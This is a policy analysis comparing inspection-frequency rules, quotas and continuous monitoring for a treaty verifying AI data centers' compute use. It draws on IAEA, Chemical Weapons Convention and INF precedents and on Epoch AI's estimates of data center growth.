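Smaller steps weaken the incentive to keep a facility just below a threshold. In the IAEA's old reactor table, a reactor just below a threshold received only one fewer visit than one just above it. A treaty could do the same by adding one visit for every 40,000 H100-equivalents and giving inspectors a right of access at all times to facilities above 480,000.

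The formulas differ in how splitting a site affects its total number of visits. Under the linear formula, a site of size 800,000 gets 20 visits a year whether its owner declares it as one site or two. Under the square-root formula, splitting it in half raises the total from 4.5 visits to 6.3, but inspectors would see each half less often, about every 115 days instead of every 82. An operator who needed only one half for a forbidden run might accept the extra visits to get that longer gap. The linear formula has the same weakness, because each half would get 10 visits instead of 20.

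The treaty therefore needs to define a site so that an operator cannot split one into two by building a wall. It could count buildings together if they share a fast network or a power supply, or if they have the same owner and are within a certain distance of each other. The IAEA's 1960s system offers a small precedent, because its rules on reporting transfers let the IAEA and a state agree to treat a complex of facilities as one unit. The power to order consolidation, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft, would also help. But operators can still use distant sites together, and Baker and colleagues say that a full verification system must look for large, decentralized collections of chips.

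### Capacity, use and predictable visits

A site's computing capacity does not show what the site is used for. A site with 800,000 H100-equivalents might be used all year to answer customers' questions, while one with 40,000 is used to train a forbidden model.

The case for visiting large sites more often depends on the compute limit. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which even a small site could pass within a day, it makes little sense to visit large sites 12 times as often as small ones. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a small site running at half its nominal speed would need about 19 months to reach it and a large one about a month, so size would be a much better guide to danger.

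Under the IAEA's agreements, facility size sets only the maximum amount of inspection. Paragraph 81 makes the actual amount depend also on the form of the material, the quality of the state's accounting, how promptly it reports, and whether its reports match what inspectors find. The older system took account of whether a state could extract plutonium from used fuel. A data center treaty could similarly reduce visits to sites whose records explain nearly all their chip-hours and increase them where too many hours are unexplained.

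Differences between chips are harder to handle. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may have very different training capacity if only one has fast links between its chips. The treaty could give each chip model a weight that reflects this, much as the effective kilogram gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. But the IAEA could keep the same definition of an effective kilogram from the 1960s system to INFCIRC/153 because uranium does not change. Chip makers keep releasing new models, so a technical body would have to keep revising the weights, and companies and governments would have reason to lobby it.

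The treaty can fix the number of visits and leave the dates open, so that operators can't predict them. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA normally gives a state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a sensitive site and at least a week's notice for most other sites, but it can make some visits without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Baker argues that chip inspections should also often come at random times and on short notice.

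Random dates can conflict with the promise that inspectors will visit every site. If inspectors had a 1 in 365 chance of visiting a small site on any given day, it would get one visit a year on average, but in 37 percent of years it would get none. A treaty could instead require one visit on a random date each year and give inspectors a chance of returning. The operator would know that at least one visit was coming and would still have a reason to comply after it.

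The burden on inspectors' time is harder to avoid. If the only violation in State A is at one small site, 213 of the 214 required visits go to compliant sites. If inspectors visited the small site in January and received a tip about it in March, they might have nobody free to go back. The treaty could require the inspectorate to keep a reserve for such cases, but that means paying for visits beyond the 214.

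### From uniform schedules to judging each state

The IAEA has dealt with the same problem for decades. Between 1988 and 1995 it developed its Safeguards Criteria, which specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often, based on the amount and type of material. The agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it applied the same standards everywhere. The criteria resemble a per-facility frequency rule more closely than the ceilings in INFCIRC/153 do.

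Nuclear safeguards have a good record at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind based on INFCIRC/153. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned diversions but never carried them out. The failures happened outside declared sites, where the IAEA repeatedly missed secret facilities and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Regular visits may have deterred cheating at declared sites, or states may have found it easier to cheat where inspectors did not go. Frequent visits to declared data centers could likewise deter cheating there or shift it to other sites.

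After these discoveries, the IAEA began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. A program it started in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. If the IAEA then concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect some facilities less than the Safeguards Criteria would require. The IAEA called this broader approach the State-level concept in its report for 2004, and in 2011 it began to tailor its plans more closely to individual states.

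IAEA analysts now work out the plausible ways a state could acquire material for a weapon and plan inspections to cover them. They also consider six factors, including the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its accounting, its cooperation, and whether inspectors can make random visits at short notice. According to Krawec, the IAEA compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, and reaches a conclusion roughly once a year. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judge in *Safeguards Culture* that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective and efficient.

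Such discretion raises a question of fairness. The IAEA (2014) assured governments that the new approach created no new rights or obligations, and promised to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It also said that checking nuclear material would remain central to its work, with most effort going to the sensitive stages of fuel production and processing. The ceilings in INFCIRC/153 therefore still apply, and the IAEA uses its judgment within them.

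An AI inspectorate would find it hard to start with that much discretion. The United States and China would each have to accept that a new body with no track record might decide that the other deserved fewer visits. A published table of visit frequencies by facility size would be easier to defend at first, even if it wasted some visits. The IAEA relaxed its uniform schedules only after years of inspections, and only for states that had given it enough information and access to justify doing so.

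## The case for combining the two rules, or for continuous monitoring

A treaty can apply different rules to different sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three rules for routine inspections of chemical plants, depending mainly on what the plants make. The treaty text published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents such as sarin, and their closest precursors. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that have some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

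| Kind of site | What decides the number of visits | Limit per site | National limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities (Part VI of the Verification Annex) | Risk, with monitoring instruments on site as well | None | None |
| Larger Schedule 2 plants (Part VII) | Risk, which inspectors assess on a first visit | Two a year | None |
| Larger Schedule 3 plants (Part VIII) and other large chemical plants (Part IX) | Weighted random selection | Two a year | Three plus 5 percent of declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower |

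The national limit in the last row covers both kinds of plant together. Challenge inspections do not count toward any of these limits.

In their first assessment of a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors consider the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored, the plant's production capacity and how easily it could switch to making weapons. A data center treaty could ask similar questions about a site's capacity and how easily its operator could switch from serving customers to training a model. The OPCW gives Schedule 2 plants at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for 96 hours. The plants in the last row get at least 120 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for no more than 24 hours.

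The Convention therefore sets visits by risk where the danger is greatest and uses a scaled quota where it is lower.

### How much a scaled quota scales

A scaled quota keeps the main attraction of an annual quota, which is that the host knows the maximum number of visits it can receive. It also grows as the state declares more sites, at a rate set by the formula, without a new negotiation.

Under the Convention's formula, State A, with 60 declared sites, would receive at most 6 inspections a year (3 + 0.05 × 60). State B's limit would be 3.75 and State C's 3.25, which round to 4 and 3, though a strict reading would also limit State B to 3. State A has 12 times as many sites as State C and 33 times the computing capacity, but its limit is less than twice as high. It would have to declare 20 more sites to add one inspection a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays there, so beyond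 that point it is a fixed annual quota.

A higher percentage changes the result considerably. The figures below leave out the cap of 20.

| Rule | State A (60 sites) | State B (15 sites) | State C (5 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plus 5% of sites | 6 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 3 plus 25% of sites | 18 | 6.75 | 4.25 |
| 3 plus 100% of sites | 63 | 18 | 8 |
| Example per-facility frequency rule | 214 | 27 | 8 |

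The cap can cancel much of the scaling. At 100 percent, a cap of 20 would cut State A's limit from 63 to 20 and leave State B's at 18.

If inspectors visited 6 different sites in State A at random each year, they would have a 10 percent chance of reaching the one site that was breaking the rules. Drafters who applied the 5 percent formula to large data centers would be borrowing from the wrong part of the Convention, because its parties wrote that formula for the plants that worried them least.

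A limit based on the number of sites also falls when operators merge them, even if total capacity stays the same. If State A moved all its chips into 15 sites of 800,000 H100-equivalents each, its limit under the 5 percent formula would drop from 6 to 3.75, the same as State B's, although it would still have almost ten times State B's capacity. A formula based on capacity avoids this. Three visits plus one for every 500,000 H100-equivalents would allow 27 visits in State A, about 5 in State B and about 4 in State C, however many buildings held the chips.

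### A mixed rule

Negotiators could combine compulsory visits to large sites with a pool of visits that inspectors may make wherever they choose. As an illustration, suppose the treaty has three provisions:

- Each site with 500,000 H100-equivalents or more receives exactly six scheduled visits a year.
- Inspectors may make further visits at any declared site, up to a national total of three plus half the number of declared sites.
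- No site receives more than four of these further visits in a year.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits to large sites | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Freely chosen visits, at most | 33 | 10 | 5 |
| Total, at most | 81 | 10 | 5 |

The first provision has to say "exactly" so that the host knows its maximum burden. If six were only a minimum, inspectors could visit a large site every week without drawing on the pool.

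State A would receive at most 81 visits, compared with 214 under the frequency rule. Inspectors would visit each of its large sites, which hold 53 percent of its capacity, about every two months. The other 52 sites would have no guaranteed visit, but if one of them were in violation, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of reaching it by using the whole pool on different sites among the 52. They could also act on a tip, which is difficult when every visit is already assigned to a site.

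The limit per site protects operators from repeated visits, but once a site reaches it, the operator knows that no further visit from the pool can come before January. If inspectors chose at random each time, about six sites in State A would reach a limit of two, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in an average year. With a limit of four, at least one site would reach it in only about one year in eight.

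The combined rule is weakest for medium sites. State A's 22 medium sites hold more than a third of its capacity and would lose the four visits a year that the frequency rule guarantees them. A company could also keep a site just under 500,000 H100-equivalents to avoid the scheduled visits. That site could still be inspected from the pool, however, and each extra site the company declared would add half a visit to the pool.

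The mixed rule is also harder to negotiate. An annual quota requires agreement on one number, while the mixed rule requires agreement on five: the cutoff for a large site, the number of scheduled visits, the fixed and proportional parts of the pool, and the limit per site. Negotiators could argue over each one, as they did over three or seven inspections in the test-ban talks.

### When visits are too far apart

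A count of chips shows what is at a site on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart argue that if routine inspections are too infrequent to detect someone moving chips and using them elsewhere, the site may need continuous monitoring, with cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter. Under the example frequency rule, the operator of a small site in State A could remove chips after one visit and have about a year to use them before the next. At a large site, the operator would have about a month.

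Visiting the largest sites more often would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart expect that advances in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large training run together. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further and makes continuous monitoring the main tool. Article V, which covers chip locations, requires a new register every 90 days and 14 days' notice of transfers. It also forbids a party to move any chips until the treaty's technical body approves, and lets inspectors watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise an operator could declare working chips broken and install them elsewhere.

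Article VII deals with what the chips are doing. Each party must accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites. The technical body chooses the methods, which may include:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at the site;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
- monitoring mechanisms on the chips, including some that could disable them remotely;
- operators' declarations of the jobs they run, with inspectors re-running some of them as a check.

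If these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off. Under Article VII, the operator therefore loses the use of the chips until it can satisfy the inspectors, which gives it a strong reason to make its site easy to verify. An annual quota instead puts the burden on inspectors, who must use another visit or accept the uncertainty when they have unanswered questions.

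The draft allows monitoring to vary by site. Military and intelligence sites might have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, while large sites that companies had used to train leading models might get closer attention. Scher and colleagues admit that these differences could make the agreement look unfair.

Several other researchers favor continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found on-site inspectors in seven and tamper-proof cameras in five. They think the full set of measures in Scher and colleagues' draft, including the power to switch chips off, is technically sufficient to prevent violations at declared sites. But they assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that are likely to raise the strongest objections to a permanent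 foreign presence.

### Thirty inspectors at Votkinsk

The best-known precedent for stationing inspectors permanently at a site is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

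Votkinsk shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors outside a sensitive factory for years. The arrangement was reciprocal and covered very few places. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory.

Monitoring the gate would be less informative at a data center. It could help stop operators from removing chips, although a server is much easier to hide than a missile. It would reveal little about training, because operators can send a finished model out over a network cable. Scher and colleagues think that measuring power use, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require monitoring inside as well.

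They also cite domestic precedents for stationing inspectors permanently inside private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. But these inspectors work for the company's own government, and a company may accept them much more readily than inspectors from a rival state.

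Staffing would be a serious problem. Keeping two resident inspectors at each of State A's 60 sites would take 120 people, and keeping 30 at each, as at Votkinsk, would take 1,800. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's worldwide force at about 100 people. They also report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire and keep enough people who understood what the chips were doing.

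### Monitoring first, visits second

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose reserving inspectors for the places where they are most needed. Their argument draws on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015, taken from Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. They found that inspectors working for an international body used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as those working for another party to the treaty. The IAEA, for example, has cameras and seals that keep working after its inspectors leave.

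They conclude that an AI treaty among many states should have its own inspectorate and three layers of verification:

- **Continuous monitoring:** A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteered.
- **On-site inspections:** Inspectors would respond to anomalies and to requests from states. They would make routine visits only to top-tier sites.
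- **Challenge inspections:** Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state had to accuse another.

If "top-tier" meant the large sites in the example, inspectors would make routine visits to eight sites in State A and none in State B or C. That would save a lot of effort, but it would leave the smaller sites to a monitoring network that might not detect several of them training one model together. Scher and Thiergart worry about this possibility.

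The historical data support this plan only loosely. They show which kinds of inspector used remote monitoring, but not whether it caught more cheating than visits did. The comparison also rests on few cases, since Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that international bodies carried out only 21 percent of the same 99 mechanisms, or about 21. What the treaties covered could also explain much of the difference, because a camera can monitor stored nuclear material much more easily than a moving missile.

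The findings may also support the opposite conclusion for the most important agreement, one between the United States and China alone. Chennery and colleagues found that in two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. A US-China agreement would belong to this group, which also includes New START and its annual quotas. But the group includes Votkinsk too, so two rivals can agree to a permanent presence of inspectors if they want one badly enough.

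### What was ready in 2026

Remote monitoring could reduce the need for resident inspectors, but the methods that would reveal the most about a training run are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how soon governments could use them. The most relevant ones are below.

| Method | What it could tell inspectors | Ansari's rating |
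|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site is doing | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Whether the chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Location checks by signal | Where a chip is | Near-term in software, but strong protection against tampering needs more research |
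| Counters on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs more research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a declared run took place as described | Needs more research |

Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their jobs. Even at that accuracy, a classifier would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and inspectors would have to investigate the false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training.

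The most informative chip-based methods could take years to develop and deploy. Ansari estimates 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, but think engineers might then add protection to existing chips within one or two years. Both forecasts rely on a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, so they are not independent.

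Inspectors could restrict training without requiring new chips by limiting the connections between groups of chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. They think operators could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. Inspectors would still need physical access to check the cables, and cameras to make sure nobody changed them afterward.

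Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported on a small group of engineers working on verification technology for data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which is hard to build when each suspects the other of hiding a back door. The recording would supply raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that activity complied with the rules.

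Technology for locating chips is further along, partly because the United States wants to stop smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that signal-based location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and easier to expand than inspections as the number of chips grows. It also finds significant shortcomings in these checks and recommends physical inspections to investigate the leads they produce.

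In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the bill's tracking requirements. Nvidia's industry association had called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Inspectors can use a location check to confirm that chips are still in the declared building, which might replace some visits to count them, but they cannot use it to determine whether the chips are training a forbidden model.

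*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes on-site checks of serial numbers, scheduled or unannounced depending on a site's risk and compliance record. It warns that people can fake such inspections, citing the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. Cameras and location checks would make it harder to fool inspectors on the day of a visit.

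### The price of certainty

Scher and colleagues think that until the technology matures, a treaty would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown of the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same fallback for states that do not trust chip monitoring. They could demand full visibility into everything the chips run or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A shutdown is far easier to verify than a permitted use, but governments would be much less willing to agree to it because the owners would lose all the income from running existing models.

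Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that states would find it hard to accept international inspectors or continuous monitoring, even though both are technically possible now. Governments that would admit 18 short inspections a year might refuse resident inspectors or foreign cameras that run continuously. A treaty could begin with visits and add instruments as they became reliable, starting at the largest sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires on-site instruments for routine checks at Schedule 1 facilities but not at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plants.

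Even then, the treaty would need a rule on visits, because inspectors would have to install the cameras, replace broken seals and check the meters for tampering. If each of State A's 60 sites needed two service trips a year, inspectors would make 120 trips. If these counted against an annual quota of 18, they would use it up before the end of February.

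## Which rule keeps up with rapid data center construction

The calculations so far assume State A has 60 sites of fixed size, but companies are building AI data centers quickly and enlarging existing ones. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a reported construction time of only 122 days for Colossus 1, in Memphis. Reaching one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

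The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI bases the seven-month figure on only ten data points. The figure equals growth of 3.3 times a year, but when the researchers varied the data within their margins of error, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, before the second half of 2027.

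The whole market is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. A treaty that limited training might slow this growth, though companies would still want chips to run models for their customers.

Growth in the number of sites is harder to measure. Epoch AI tracked 13 sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent in September 2026, but much of that increase came from a wider search. By early December it covered 96 sites with an estimated 46 percent, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

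### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI's researchers look for cleared land and new roofs on free, low-resolution satellite images, which are available about every three days. Permits tell them how many buildings and backup generators a company plans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they then estimate the computing capacity:

1. They count the cooling units on sharper images and estimate each unit's capacity from its size and fans.
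2. They add these up and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment, which gives the power available to the computers.
3. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.
4. They multiply by the chip's peak speed and convert the result to H100-equivalents.

Because images cannot show which chips are inside, the researchers usually infer the model from what the company has been buying.

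The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers used seven cooling towers to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The equivalent margin for computing capacity is a factor of 1.3 at record-holding sites and 1.5 elsewhere, and the dates may be off by three to six months. A site estimated at 400,000 H100-equivalents could therefore easily hold 270,000 or 600,000. The example frequency rule would require 4 visits a year at 270,000 and 12 at 600,000.

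Researchers can also miss sites altogether, especially those below 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images with public claims about sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that nobody should rely on company timelines or permits alone. Inspectors could use outside estimates to challenge a declaration, but the treaty should base the number of visits on the chip register.

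### Twice as many sites

Suppose State A doubles from 60 to 120 sites with the same mix of sizes.

| Rule | Visits a year at 60 sites | Visits a year at 120 sites | Visits per site, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual quota | 18 | 18 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| 3 plus 5% of sites | 6 | 9 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| 3 plus 25% of sites | 18 | 33 | 0.30 → 0.28 |
| Mixed rule, at most | 81 | 159 | 1.35 → 1.33 |
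| Per-facility frequency rule | 214 | 428 | 3.57 → 3.57 |

Under the annual quota, the chance that random visits reach a single violating site falls from 30 to 15 percent. Governments may not notice the drop, because it happens without anyone breaking the treaty or inspectors doing less work.

A shortage of inspectors would be obvious under the frequency rule. If the inspectorate could still make only 214 visits a year, it would miss half of those the treaty required and would have to choose which sites to skip. Each site would still get 1.8 visits a year on average, 12 times as many as under the quota, but only because the frequency rule started with 214 visits and the quota with 18.

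### The same number of sites, but larger

A company can also add chips to a site it has already declared. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 92,000 H100-equivalents in mid-October 2025, 410,000 in mid-January 2026 and 680,000 in mid-May. Under the example steps, the site would have gone from one visit a year to four and then to 12 within about seven months. If inspectors had visited in October and kept to the original annual schedule, they would not have returned until the site was more than seven times as large.

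Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, went from about 18,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 310,000 the following May and 637,000 by late November. It too would have moved from the lowest step to the highest, in about 13 months.

A rule that counts sites does not adjust for this growth. Even a new building may not change the count, depending on how the treaty defines a site. Epoch AI, for instance, generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner.

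In the next table, State A keeps its 60 sites and each site's capacity doubles every nine months. Real growth would be less even, and some of it would come from new sites.

| Time from now | State A's capacity in H100-equivalents | Annual quota | 3 plus one visit per 500,000 H100-equivalents | Frequency rule with steps | Frequency rule with linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 million | 18 | 27 | 214 | 300 |
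| 9 months | 24 million | 18 | 51 | 214 | 600 |
| 18 months | 48 million | 18 | 99 | 480 | 1,200 |
| 27 months | 96 million | 18 | 195 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 3 years | 192 million | 18 | 387 | 720 | 4,800 |

The first doubling does not change how often any site is visited under the step rule. Medium sites grow to 400,000 H100-equivalents and small ones to 80,000, both just below the next step, and the large sites are already on the top step. After three years every site is on the top step and gets 12 visits a year.

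Inspections under the linear formula keep up with capacity, but no inspectorate could sustain them for long. After three years, the formula would require 80 visits a year to the average site, which amounts to continuous monitoring. A quota based on capacity grows at almost the same rate but starts much lower, so an inspectorate could sustain it for longer.

### Keeping the numbers current

The simplest remedy for an outdated quota is to recalculate it automatically from the register. If capacity doubled every nine months, a quota recalculated once a year would reflect only about 40 percent of actual capacity by the end of the year. Recalculating it with each 90-day register would raise that to about 80 percent. The host would no longer have a fixed maximum, but it could work out how many visits to expect from its own construction plans.

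If the treaty banned training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, it would be a mistake for a frequency rule to raise its cutoffs as the industry grew, even to keep the workload steady. A site with 80,000 H100-equivalents can reach the limit twice as fast as one with 40,000, even if every other site has doubled too.

Early declarations would give inspectors time to prepare. The IAEA already tries to plan for inspections while engineers are still designing new kinds of nuclear facilities, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A data center treaty could require a state to declare a site before clearing the land, and inspectors could agree with the builders on where to put cameras and meters. Baker suggests that inspectors could also check the building's layout against its declared design to look for secret rooms for chips.

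States may not declare new data centers when required. Iran, for example, has refused to follow an IAEA rule that requires early design information about new nuclear facilities. Satellites could expose some undeclared data centers before they start operating, which Epoch AI assumes usually happens about 150 days after the roof is finished. But the warning time can be much shorter. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, describes how Meta installed chips in climate-controlled tents before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured.

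Satellites may also miss some data centers. The Federation of American Scientists report notes that operators may put small and medium ones in existing buildings, where they are harder to recognize from above. The treaty should therefore require a declaration whenever an operator plans to install covered chips, even in an existing building.

A scaled quota should count a site only once its chips arrive, because many planned sites do not open on time. According to SynMax, developers announced nearly 600 American data center projects for 2026, but only about 200 were likely to come online that year. A quota based on announcements would have been about three times too high.

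The best time for a first visit is before the operator has used the chips, when inspectors could check serial numbers and attach seals. They would know when to come from the 14 days' notice of chip transfers in Scher and colleagues' draft. But if State A added 60 sites in a year, the 60 first visits would be more than three times its annual quota, so the treaty would have to count them separately.

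A site that opens in stages needs more than a first visit, so the treaty could require another whenever the site's capacity had doubled since the last one. For Prometheus, that would have meant three visits between October 2025 and the end of May 2026. If all of State A's sites doubled every nine months, the rule would require at most 80 visits a year, and fewer in practice because scheduled visits would often happen before a site's capacity had doubled. Inspectors would go where their information was most out of date, and the requirement would work with either a quota or a frequency rule.

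Review clauses, which oblige the parties to reconsider the numbers at set times, are too slow to keep up with construction on their own. With capacity doubling every nine months, a two-year review would come after sixfold growth and a five-year review after hundredfold growth. The IAEA began a project in 2019 to make its inspection plans for some states more consistent, and did not finalize the new procedure until 2024. A review also gives each side a chance to block any change. The treaty should therefore let the automatic formula continue if the parties cannot agree on a new one.

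### How many inspectors this would take

Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days on more than 3,000 visits and other field checks in 2023, or between four and five days each. At that rate, State A's 18 visits under the quota would take 84 inspector-days a year. The frequency rule would take about 1,000, rising to 2,000 if the number of sites doubled.

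If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site and the rest on travel, preparation and reports, inspecting State A under the frequency rule would take 10 inspectors now and 20 after the doubling. Visits to large data centers might take much longer than the IAEA's average. Baker notes that a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors up to two weeks. If each of State A's eight large sites needed one such inventory a year, the total would be about 21 inspectors now and 42 after the doubling. That is still far fewer than the 120 needed to keep two resident inspectors at each of the original 60 sites.

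Inspectors' salaries would be small compared with the cost of the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings costs $38 billion. Paying 42 inspectors $1 million each, to compete with AI companies, would cost about a tenth of a percent of that per year. It would be harder to find and train inspectors as quickly as companies build. Ansari identifies labor as the main limitation of physical inspections.

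In 2023, Baker tried to estimate the worldwide cost of inspecting AI chips. Sources at the time put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000, and Baker assumed that far fewer held advanced AI chips. Baker compared this with the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year, among other measures, and concluded that inspecting AI chips would cost either less than nuclear inspections or roughly the same, meaning less than ten times as much. Baker warned that the calculations were extremely rough.

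The comparison still looks reasonable for large sites. If the sites that Epoch AI does not track were the same size on average as those it tracks, there would be about 210 sites worldwide. At State A's average of 3.6 visits per site a year, they would need about 750 visits, a quarter of the IAEA's annual total. But the untracked sites are probably smaller and more numerous.

Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted 831 data centers of all kinds under construction worldwide in September 2025, with an average of 28 megawatts each. An average site filled with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would hold about 33,000 H100-equivalents and get one visit a year under the example steps. If all 831 became AI data centers, they would add a workload equal to more than a quarter of the IAEA's current one. A cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues'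 draft, would also cover clusters too small to be included in any of these counts.

Counting chips would be more manageable. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. By Baker's formula, inspectors would have to check about 4,600 randomly chosen chips to have a 90 percent chance of noticing 10,000 missing among 20 million. For comparison, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

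The IAEA's resources have not grown with its task. The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under its safeguards keep increasing, and the head of its safeguards department said that "our workload will only keep growing" (IAEA). Yet the agency made about as many field visits in 2025 as in 2019. Its new procedure had to fit within existing resources, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the states concerned. The agency increasingly relies on better technology and random selection to make up the difference. The nuclear sector grows slowly enough for that to work, but an AI inspectorate with a flat budget would fall behind within a year or two.

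To keep the workload manageable, Baker also proposed limiting the number of data centers that governments authorize to hold advanced AI chips. This limit would encourage companies to put more chips in each data center, so the treaty would still need to base visits on computing capacity.

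## Whether periodic visits can catch a training run that lasts weeks

Even if the number of visits keeps up with construction, inspectors may reach a site only after a forbidden training run has finished. That risk depends first on how long runs last, and publicly documented runs seem long enough to help inspectors catch them in progress.

### How long runs last

Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. In its list of notable models, the six that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have a known training time trained for 89 to 104 days. GPT-4 took 95 days, Llama 3.1 took 89 and Grok 3 took 90. Inspectors who came every three months would almost certainly have arrived during each of these runs.

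The trend toward longer training runs has a limit of about nine months. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. Developers who wanted still larger runs would then have to use more chips.

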